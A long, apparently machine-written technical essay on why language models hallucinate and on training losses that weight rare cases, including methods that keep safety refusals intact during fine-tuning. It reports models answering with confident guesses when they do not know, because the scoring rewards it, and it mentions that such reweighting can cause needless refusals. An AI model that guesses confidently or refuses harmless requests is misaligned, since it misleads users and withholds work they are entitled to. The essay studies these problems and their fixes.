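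Replay also depends on who controls the training. Li and colleagues pretrained a model on text with a short safety verdict after each passage, then taught it to judge its own answers in the same way. After training on harmless mathematics, the model's rate of unsafe answers was 0% with about 30 replayed examples and a chat template that prompted a verdict at the start of each answer, compared with 20.75% without both measures. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose these measures on its customers, but not on someone who has downloaded the weights.

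## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Models fresh from pretraining rarely output "I don't know", whereas a model that stops refusing has usually lost a behavior it learned in safety training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

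Researchers call a plausible falsehood produced by a model a hallucination. Kalai and his three co-authors, a group with three members at OpenAI, offer two explanations. The first is that minimizing cross-entropy pushes a model to produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The second is that benchmarks that count only right answers give developers a reason not to correct the guessing.

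### From writing to judging

In the first argument, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a well-calibrated model that is bad at judging must also make errors when it writes.

Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The judging test draws half its items from the training distribution p, which contains only valid statements, and half uniformly at random from E. A language model q can take this test under a simple rule: accept a statement if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the probability that the model writes an error and err_iiv ("is it valid") the share of test items it misjudges. Then

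err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration.

Suppose each statement gives a birthday for one of 100 people, and the model has seen none of their birthdays. With 365 possible dates per person, 100 statements are valid and 36,400 are errors. The model can do no better than give all 36,500 statements the same probability. That probability, 1/36,500, is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model rejects every statement. It is wrong about all the valid ones, which make up half the test. With err_iiv at 0.5 and δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

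The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. When the model accepts an error, it writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the writing error as to the judging error. When the model rejects valid statements, the proof relies on calibration. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since none of them gets more than 1/|E|, and the rest must go to errors.

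### Why cross-entropy favors calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicted a 70% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak form of this. Let T be the set of statements that the model accepts. Then

δ = |q(T) − p(T)|

so δ is zero if the model gives the accepted statements the same total probability as the training distribution does.

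Minimizing cross-entropy pushes δ towards zero. If we multiply the model's probability for every statement in T by a factor s, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one, the derivative of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is q(T) − p(T). If the model puts 0.7 on T and the training distribution puts 0.6 there, reducing s can lower the loss by up to 0.023 nats. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end pretraining with a small δ. This fits OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

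Calibration in this sense can conflict with honesty. Suppose that text about a certain kind of obscure person gives a birthday 90% of the time and admits ignorance 10% of the time, and that the model hasn't learned the date. Its expected loss is lowest if it puts 10% probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates. That loss is 5.6 nats if the whole answer counts as a single unit, compared with 9.5 for a model that answers "I don't know" 99% of the time. Minimizing the training loss therefore favors a model that states a wrong birthday about nine times in ten.

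Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text helps only in proportion to how many are added. The model learns to produce them about as often as they appear in similar contexts, whether or not it can answer correctly. Such admissions are rare in ordinary text because people seldom write about facts they don't know, such as someone's birthday.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a base model (one that has had only pretraining) will have to guess by using an idea of Alan Turing's, that the chance of the next item in a sample being new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear once, about 20% of further birthday questions should be about people who are not in the training set, and a calibrated model will get nearly all of those questions wrong.

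The formal version assumes arbitrary facts, where no pattern links the question to the answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, excluding admissions of ignorance; m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays); and N is the number of training examples. The correction for sample size matters more than the popular summary of the result suggests. With sr at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

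The bound would still hold if a model memorized every fact that appears once in its training data, because the errors are about facts it never saw. The facts that appear once only indicate how many others are missing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in Nature, reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship. The bound also fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since nearly all capitals appear many times in the training data.

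### The arithmetic of guessing

Later training could in principle remove a base model's guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else. Such a program would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that would hardly matter to its users.

Their second argument explains why guessing survives. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability c of being right expects

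c − L(1 − c)

from answering, so it should answer only if c is above L/(1 + L). The table gives the expected score for four levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer only above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

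Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than saying "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

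Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

### Two models and one ranking

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much the choice of score can matter. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the questions, first alone and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

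| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini in accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer reverses the order, with o4-mini scoring −56.2 and GPT-5-mini scoring −4.8.

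The last row suggests that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. If it had guessed from the start, it would also have had the higher accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

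| Model | Plain question, L = 0 | Plain question, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71; 0.61 | 0.43; 0.52 | 0.71; 0.73 | 0.46; 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49; 0.42 | 0.05; 0.28 | 0.50; 0.51 | 0.18; 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49; 0.36 | 0.02; 0.21 | 0.49; 0.51 | 0.22; 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37; 0.34 | 0.07; 0.14 | 0.46; 0.47 | 0.14; 0.17 |

For GPT-5 on plain questions, these scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every score, but the comparison at L = 0 is not quite fair because the safeguard picked the better of the two answers there instead of abstaining. The gain at L = 0 therefore came partly from a different procedure.

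All four models were also overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, each averaged a negative score, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

### Guessing in autumn 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, that separates knowledge from guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

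wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. The firm also reports a net score that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones equally and gives zero for abstaining.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports much higher rates for two OpenAI models at maximum effort, 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model, so a model can know a great deal and still have a high hallucination rate.

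Some leading models probably guess even more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrong and had a hallucination rate near 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Claude leads by about 9 points on accuracy, but Gemini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

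Rates can change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose slightly. Such a large drop without a loss of accuracy suggests that much of the earlier guessing was avoidable. The later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that guessing increased again, because the firm removed easy questions from the benchmark in October.

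The incentives may be changing. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high place on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

### How training removes and restores abstention

A reward that checks only for the right answer gives the same score to a wrong answer and a justified abstention. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a benchmark's scoring rule can become the training objective. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

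Suppose a model produces eight answers to a hard problem: one right, six wrong and one "I don't know". If the right answer scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.125. The abstention is 0.125 below average, like the wrong answers, so training makes it less likely. If abstaining scores 0.3 instead, the average rises to 0.1625 and the abstention is 0.1375 above it, so training makes it more likely.

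Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found evidence consistent with this account in *AbstentionBench*. They tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer directly, including questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Fine-tuning for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models get much of their training. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

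Models that guess may still detect that a question is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a question is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, training has weakened the link between detecting such questions and abstaining, which should be easier to repair than a missing ability.

However, *AbstentionBench* and AA-Omniscience test somewhat different things. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes questions that nobody could answer as asked from questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. The lower hallucination rates of 2026 are for the second kind, so they don't show that reasoning models have stopped answering unanswerable questions.

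Rewarding abstention directly can restore it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Supervised training on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning sometimes helped models abstain in more of the cases where they should. The size of the reward must be chosen carefully. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, a reward of 0.3 for abstaining makes guessing worthwhile above 30% confidence, while a reward of 0.9 would lead a model to abstain even when it is 85% sure.

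Quantized models gave many of their new wrong answers with moderate confidence, and truncated distillation can drop an unlikely caveat from the training target. This evidence on compression is more indirect because neither result measures how often a compressed model abstains. A direct test would compare how often the model abstains before and after compression, separately for questions the original model could and could not answer.

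### Objections to the theory

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala has no notion of truth beyond the training distribution. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is accurate. The 2025 theorem largely avoids this problem because V can include true statements that never appear in the training text, and the theorem requires only that the text contain no errors.

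Another difficulty is that many hallucinations don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although the answer was in the prompt, probably because models read tokens instead of letters. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination, even though published works usually appear in many places, so few of them should be facts that appear only once. They suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means the singleton bound doesn't explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

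The argument about benchmarks has weaker support than the theorem. Its arithmetic holds for any score that gives no credit for abstaining, though *The Missing "I Don't Know"* notes that it applies most strongly to multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess may be right. But Kalai and colleagues have not shown that developers' pursuit of accuracy caused the guessing in today's chatbots. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to more than 55%, so other training decisions must matter a great deal.

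Open rubrics state the penalty for a wrong answer, so they don't measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. Models need that ability because people rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do. Scoring every answer as right, wrong or absent also leaves no category for a hedged answer such as "I think it was 1912, but check", which is often the most useful reply.

### Rare facts and the price of an error

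Rarity explains which facts a base model lacks, but not why the model guesses at them. Giving rare contexts more weight in the loss would make the model match the training text more closely in those contexts, including how rarely the text admits ignorance. In the birthday example, the honest model has a loss 3.8 nats higher than the guessing model on every such question, however common those questions are. The model omits an honesty caveat because the caveat has low probability in the target distribution, and averaging the loss over other contexts does not cause this.

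The scores used after pretraining provide even clearer evidence that the penalty for a wrong answer matters more than the rarity of uncertain cases. Uncertainty is common on SimpleQA, where GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the questions, so the average isn't hiding a small group of examples. Accuracy and the net score are both averages over the same questions, and changing only the penalty for a wrong answer reverses the ranking of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

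When a model is seldom unsure, guessing has little effect on its average score. If it has a 60% chance of being right on 2% of questions, guessing on them instead of saying it does not know lowers the average by only 0.012 points, even with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. A slight improvement on the other questions would hide that loss. Where a single wrong answer could be dangerous, as with a drug dose, the penalty would have to be far larger than 3, or the uncertain questions would have to be scored separately.

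## Training objectives that give rare cases more weight

A developer who thinks rare cases matter more than their share of the data suggests can give them more weight in the training loss. The contrastive quantization loss and tail-aware distillation each do this for one narrow purpose, but more general methods exist, and most predate today's chatbots. These methods can also be used to test directly whether averaging causes neglect. If a model neglects a rare case when trained on the average loss but not when trained on a different loss, the averaging caused the neglect.

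### Alternatives to the mean

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on 99.9% of cases and 8 on the other 0.1%. Its mean loss is 2.006. Each training step follows a weighted sum of the gradients for individual cases, and when the objective is the mean loss, the rare cases get 0.1% of the total weight.

The simplest alternative multiplies each loss ℓᵢ by a fixed importance weight aᵢ:

L = Σ aᵢℓᵢ / Σ aᵢ

If rare cases have a weight of 100 and ordinary ones a weight of 1, L is 2.55.

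Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest losses. In the example, the worst 1% of cases is one-tenth rare cases and nine-tenths ordinary ones, so CVaR is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6. With α at 0.1%, CVaR includes only the rare group and equals 8.

Exponential tilting gives large losses more influence without a sharp cutoff. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, define the tilted loss over N cases as

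L(t) = (1/t) ln [(1/N) Σ exp(tℓᵢ)]

Tilted empirical risk minimization weights each case's gradient in proportion to exp(tℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that case and t is a parameter that, when positive, gives high-loss cases more weight. The objective approaches the mean loss as t nears zero and the largest single loss as t grows.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) requires the developer to sort the cases into groups beforehand. It then minimizes the worst-group loss, where L_g is the mean loss of group g:

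L = max L_g, over all groups g

| Objective | Loss in the example | Rare group's share of the gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.006 | 0.1% |
| Importance weight of 100 | 2.55 | 9% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 2.6 | 10% |
| Tilting, t = 1 | 2.34 | 29% |
| Tilting, t = 2 | 4.55 | 99% |
| Worst group | 8 | 100% |

Tilting adjusts its weights as the model improves. If training lowers the rare group's loss from 8 to 4, the group's share of the total weight at t = 2 falls from 99% to 5%, even though its loss is still twice every other group's. Under group DRO, the share stays at 100% until another group has an equally high loss, while importance weights stay fixed throughout training. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, 2021) relates tilting to both CVaR and distributionally robust optimization.

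Reducing a model's largest loss can raise its average loss. For a class of simple models, Li and colleagues prove that as t rises, the trained model's largest loss never increases and its average loss never decreases.

Tilting also has to be applied to many cases at once, because with a single case the formula reduces to that case's loss, ℓ, whatever the value of t. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) reports that tilting loses its benefits when training is online, and proposes a modified version for that setting. Larger batches help only if they contain the rare cases, and in the example, 61% of random batches of 500 contain none.

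### Weights that change the target

Focal loss needs no groups, because it reduces the weight of whatever the model already predicts well. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for programs that check about 100,000 locations in an image, only a few of which contain an object. If p is the probability of the right answer, the loss is

FL = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

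"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" found that γ = 2 worked best. Suppose a program gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 at each of 100,000 background locations and 0.1 at each of ten real objects. The background then makes up 98% of the total loss under ordinary log loss, but only about 0.5% under focal loss. Focal loss would do little in the previous example, because even the ordinary cases there have a loss of 2, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.14.

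Focal loss also changes what the best possible model would predict. Suppose the right answer to a type of question is "yes" 90% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.69. This happens because the weight in focal loss depends on which answer turns out to be right. A weight that depends only on the context multiplies the loss on both answers equally, so it doesn't change the best prediction.

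A skewed target could be useful for honesty caveats. In the birthday example, where admissions of ignorance appear in the text 10% of the time, giving only those admissions a weight of 9 would raise their ideal probability to 50%. But the same weight would also make the model admit ignorance more often on questions it can answer. If admissions follow 1% of those questions in the text, the model would produce them about 8% of the time.

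### Why group DRO needs regularization

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on three datasets in which a clue usually predicts the correct label but misleads in rare cases. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the celebrity photographs that Hooker and colleagues used to test pruning, the rare group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of 162,770 images. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Only 1,521 of its 206,175 training pairs contain such a word even though the first sentence implies the second.

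Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it takes an example from a group, computes the loss ℓ and updates that group's weight:

q_g ← q_g · exp(ηℓ)

The algorithm rescales the group weights to add up to one, then takes a gradient step on the example, multiplied by its group's weight, q_g. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 8, with η at 0.1. After one update for each group, the weights are 35% and 65%. After ten updates each, if the losses haven't changed, the weights are 0.2% and 99.8%. Sagawa and colleagues found that changing the weights gradually, rather than switching to the worst group at every step, was important for stability.

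The table gives test accuracy in percent. Each cell shows the accuracy of the model trained on the mean loss, followed by that of the model trained with group DRO.

| Data | Regularization | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3; 97.4 | 60.0; 76.9 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8; 94.7 | 41.1; 41.1 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5; 82.0 | 65.7; 66.4 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7; 96.6 | 21.3; 84.6 |
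| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8; 93.5 | 37.8; 86.7 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8; 93.2 | 6.7; 86.0 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6; 91.8 | 25.0; 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8; 81.4 | 66.0; 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. Models trained with either objective had fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. When every training loss is near zero, the mean and the worst-group loss are both near their minimum, so switching between them makes little difference. The models still did badly on new examples from the rare group because they had memorized that group's training examples without learning anything general from them. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO gained 17 points even with standard settings.

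Regularization keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues regularized their models by either putting a much stronger penalty on large parameters or stopping training early. The model then has to trade some groups off against others, and the loss determines which groups it fits worst. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the model trained on average loss classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% under group DRO, so averaging did cause the neglect in this case. Without group DRO, stronger regularization lowered this rare group's test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

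Pretraining a language model probably resembles the regularized case, since no model can predict ordinary text perfectly. Fine-tuning for many passes over a few hundred refusals is closer to the memorized case.

Small groups overfit even with regularization. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for group size n_g to the objective:

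L = max [L_g + C/√n_g], over all groups g

With C = 2, the allowance is 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.06 for a group of 1,000. The allowance raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the small groups did better and the large ones did worse.

Equal sampling, which draws from every group equally often, achieved much of the same gain on CelebA. With all methods tuned more thoroughly, worst-group accuracy there was 47.8% when training on the mean loss, 83.3% with equal sampling and 88.9% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, the figures were 66.4%, 64.8% and 77.7%, because equal sampling overemphasized the rare group and the model did badly on others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of fixed weights can reproduce the group DRO solution when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Neural networks' losses are not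 convex, and fixed weights can then fall short. In the paper's example with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every possible weighting leads to 1.0.

### Hard text and bad text

CVaR doesn't need groups, but because it concentrates on the examples with the highest losses, it also concentrates on the lowest-quality data. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applied CVaR to a mixture of restaurant reviews and news. A small Transformer trained on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding news until reviews made up only 10% of the text raised the perplexity to 43. The number of reviews stayed the same, so missing data can't explain the rise, though training on the mixture for the same number of steps also uses each review less often.

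Applying CVaR to individual sentences made results far worse, with perplexity above 80. The sentences with the highest losses were often ungrammatical fragments that no one would want the model to learn. Oren and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into ten topics automatically and applied CVaR to the topics. Averaging the losses within each topic keeps a garbled sentence from dominating.

The method also had to account for some topics being inherently harder to predict. Suppose news has a loss of 4.5 where the best possible model would score 4.4, and reviews have a loss of 3.8 where the best would score 3.3. News has the higher loss, but reviews have more room for improvement. The method therefore subtracts an estimate of each topic's best possible loss. It lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by adding news to the training data. When the training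 data contained only reviews, the most cautious setting raised perplexity by about 2 points.

A positive tilt gives more weight to high-loss examples, which can include wrong labels as well as rare cases. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on data with 40% label noise, a negative tilt (t = −2), which reduces the weight of large losses, raised accuracy from 71.9% to 76.8%. In safety training, a bad example that complies with a dangerous request has a high loss under a model that refuses well, just as a hard case would. If its loss is 4.6, tilting with t = 1 gives it about 100 times the weight of an example with a loss near zero. Li and colleagues suggest tilting at two levels, for instance with a negative t within each group to reduce the weight of bad examples and a positive t across groups to give more weight to the group with the highest loss.

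### From weights to data mixtures

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the training data for a larger model. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO, where each source's loss was its excess over the reference model's:

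excess = mean of max(ℓ − ℓ_ref, 0), over the source's tokens

Finally, they averaged the source weights over the run, resampled The Pile in those proportions and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it with the ordinary mean loss. This model needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of a model trained on the original mixture, and its final average accuracy was 6.5 points higher. It also had lower perplexity on all 22 sources, including those whose share had shrunk.

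The method gave some rare sources more weight and others less. Philosophy papers went from 0.3% of the data to 2.7%, but a set of mathematics exercises fell from 2.0% to 0.2%, and one collection of general web text rose from 11% to 61%. When Xie and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the weights, a different web collection gained the most. The new weights probably avoided hurting average performance because The Pile's creators had set the original proportions by judgment.

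Group DRO protects only the groups that someone has defined, so sorting text by source or topic would not protect refusals, which are neither. Suppose the token that decides a refusal is one in 300,000 overall, and all refusals fall in a source that holds a tenth of the text. The token is still only one in 30,000 within that source, so if the model stopped refusing, the source's mean loss would barely change, much like the overall mean.

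### Weighting by consequence

Importance weights can also reflect how serious an error is, which the mean loss leaves out. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this for air traffic control, where a model had to extract the callsign, altitude, heading and other details from a controller's instruction. Forty controllers rated how serious it would be to miss each kind of information. Altitude, runway and callsign scored about 8.8 out of 10, heading 7.2 and speed 2.6.

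Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,035 examples, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with more weight on the tokens for critical details. The weighted loss raised the share of headings that the model extracted exactly from 20.8% to 67.7%. The share of instructions with every required detail correct rose from 39.6% to 58.4%, and the usual unweighted score also improved, from 0.700 to 0.772.

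These gains may not come entirely from the weighted loss, because the weighted model also trained for three passes through the data and the ordinary model for only two. Many of the missed headings were also formatting errors, in which the model had found the number but put it in the wrong field. Without any training, better prompts raised average heading recall across four models from 20.9% to 76.9%. Headings appear in about a fifth of the test instructions, so the experiment concerns high-stakes details more than rare ones.

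They also propose a score that does not let many small successes make up for one serious miss. If mᵢ is 1 when the model gets detail i right and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the detail's weight, the score is

S = exp [Σ wᵢ ln(0.00001 + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ]

For example, an instruction might contain a callsign and an altitude, each with weight 1, and a condition with weight 0.5. If the model misses only the altitude, a weighted average gives 0.6 and this score gives 0.01. This score also agreed better with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.59 for the weighted average and 0.44 for the ordinary score.

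### Rare tokens and the wrong language

Giving rare tokens more weight can help the wrong group. In *When the Weakest Language Keeps Moving*, Liao, Chen and Ji (2026) trained very small byte-level models on English, Dutch and Chinese and tried to narrow the gap between the languages' losses. In some runs, Chinese made up half of the training text. One loss function also gave more weight to byte values that were less frequent overall.

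| Training | English loss | Dutch loss | Chinese loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Chinese | 2.436 | 2.344 | 1.926 | 0.511 |
| Half Chinese, rare bytes weighted | 2.532 | 2.425 | 1.869 | 0.663 |

Chinese had the lowest loss of the three languages even with equal amounts of text, and the extra Chinese text widened its lead. Weighting rare bytes lowered the loss on Chinese further and raised it on English and Dutch. The same thing happened in a second set of runs, where the gap grew from 0.348 to 0.481. Byte frequency does not change during training, so a weight based on it can't adjust when a different language becomes the weakest.

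A weight that followed current losses did better, cutting the gap in the second set of runs from 0.348 to 0.232. But adjusting the amount of text in each language during training cut it to 0.118, and using equal amounts throughout gave 0.119. These models had only two layers and trained for 240 steps, so the results are weak evidence about large models. They do show that the rare cases and the neglected cases can be different, even in a simple setting.

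### Extra weight on refusals

Models often refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in a language with less training data. To reduce this gap, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained each model to imitate itself. The teacher copy sees the request in English as well as the target language, along with an instruction to reason in English. The student copy sees only the target language. Each token of the answer has the weight

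w = (1 − H/ln 32) · (1 − p)

where H is the entropy of the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, rescaled to add up to one, and p is the student's probability for the teacher's first choice. The second factor resembles focal loss. The first keeps the weight low wherever the teacher is unsure, so unpredictable words don't count as hard cases.

If the teacher gives a refusal token a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.01, that token's weight is about 100 times that of a token to which both give 0.99. In practice, the tokens that GPT-4o marked as critical for safety had an average weight only 1.6 to 1.7 times that of the rest.

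The table gives the percentage of unsafe or unusable answers on MultiJail, averaged over ten languages. The student models in the last two columns were trained on text they had generated.

| Model | Before | Distilled, equal weights | Distilled, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Weighting helped in all 16 comparisons that Qin and colleagues made across four models, two test sets and two kinds of training text, but most of the improvement came from distillation. The failure rate counts unusable answers as well as unsafe ones, and unusable answers account for much of Qwen's remaining failures. When Qwen was trained on the teacher's text, 57% of its Swahili answers were unusable and only 7% were unsafe.

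*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use extra weight to protect refusals during fine-tuning. The researchers compared a chat model with its pretrained version on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, including "I", "cannot" and "provide". While the model learned a new task, an added KL term kept its probabilities for those tokens close to those of the original chat model. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) describes a similar method that constrains the logits of a preset list of safety tokens.

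In the main test, a tenth of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests as components were added one at a time.

| Training | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.7 | 95.0 |
| KL on all tokens | 36.7 | 73.0 |
| KL on the 50 safety tokens | 25.9 | 69.0 |
| More weight on the most important of these | 18.9 | 51.5 |
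| Corrected reference | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Correction reduced later in the answer | 5.8 | 13.5 |

The corrected reference made the largest difference on HarmBench. When a training answer has already begun to comply with a harmful request, the original chat model, given the same text, may also predict that the answer will continue. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed in the chat model's predictions with the harmful request left out of its input. Before this correction, part of the extra weight went to a target that itself favored compliance, a problem that adding more weight could not fix.

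The fourth row also involves more than a change of weight, because its formula multiplies the chat model's probabilities by the token weights and rescales them, but does not do the same to the probabilities of the model in training. If two safety tokens are equally likely and one has three times the weight of the other, the new target is 75% and 25%. The loss therefore trains the model to use the most typical refusal words more often than the chat model would.

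This may cause needless refusals. In a separate test on a pretrained model, Wang and colleagues added a constant to the logits of the 50 tokens at every step, and unsafe answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. The same boost would apply to harmless questions, and the rate of unsafe answers doesn't measure whether the model now refuses those too. Replaying stored refusals had the side effect of needless refusals.

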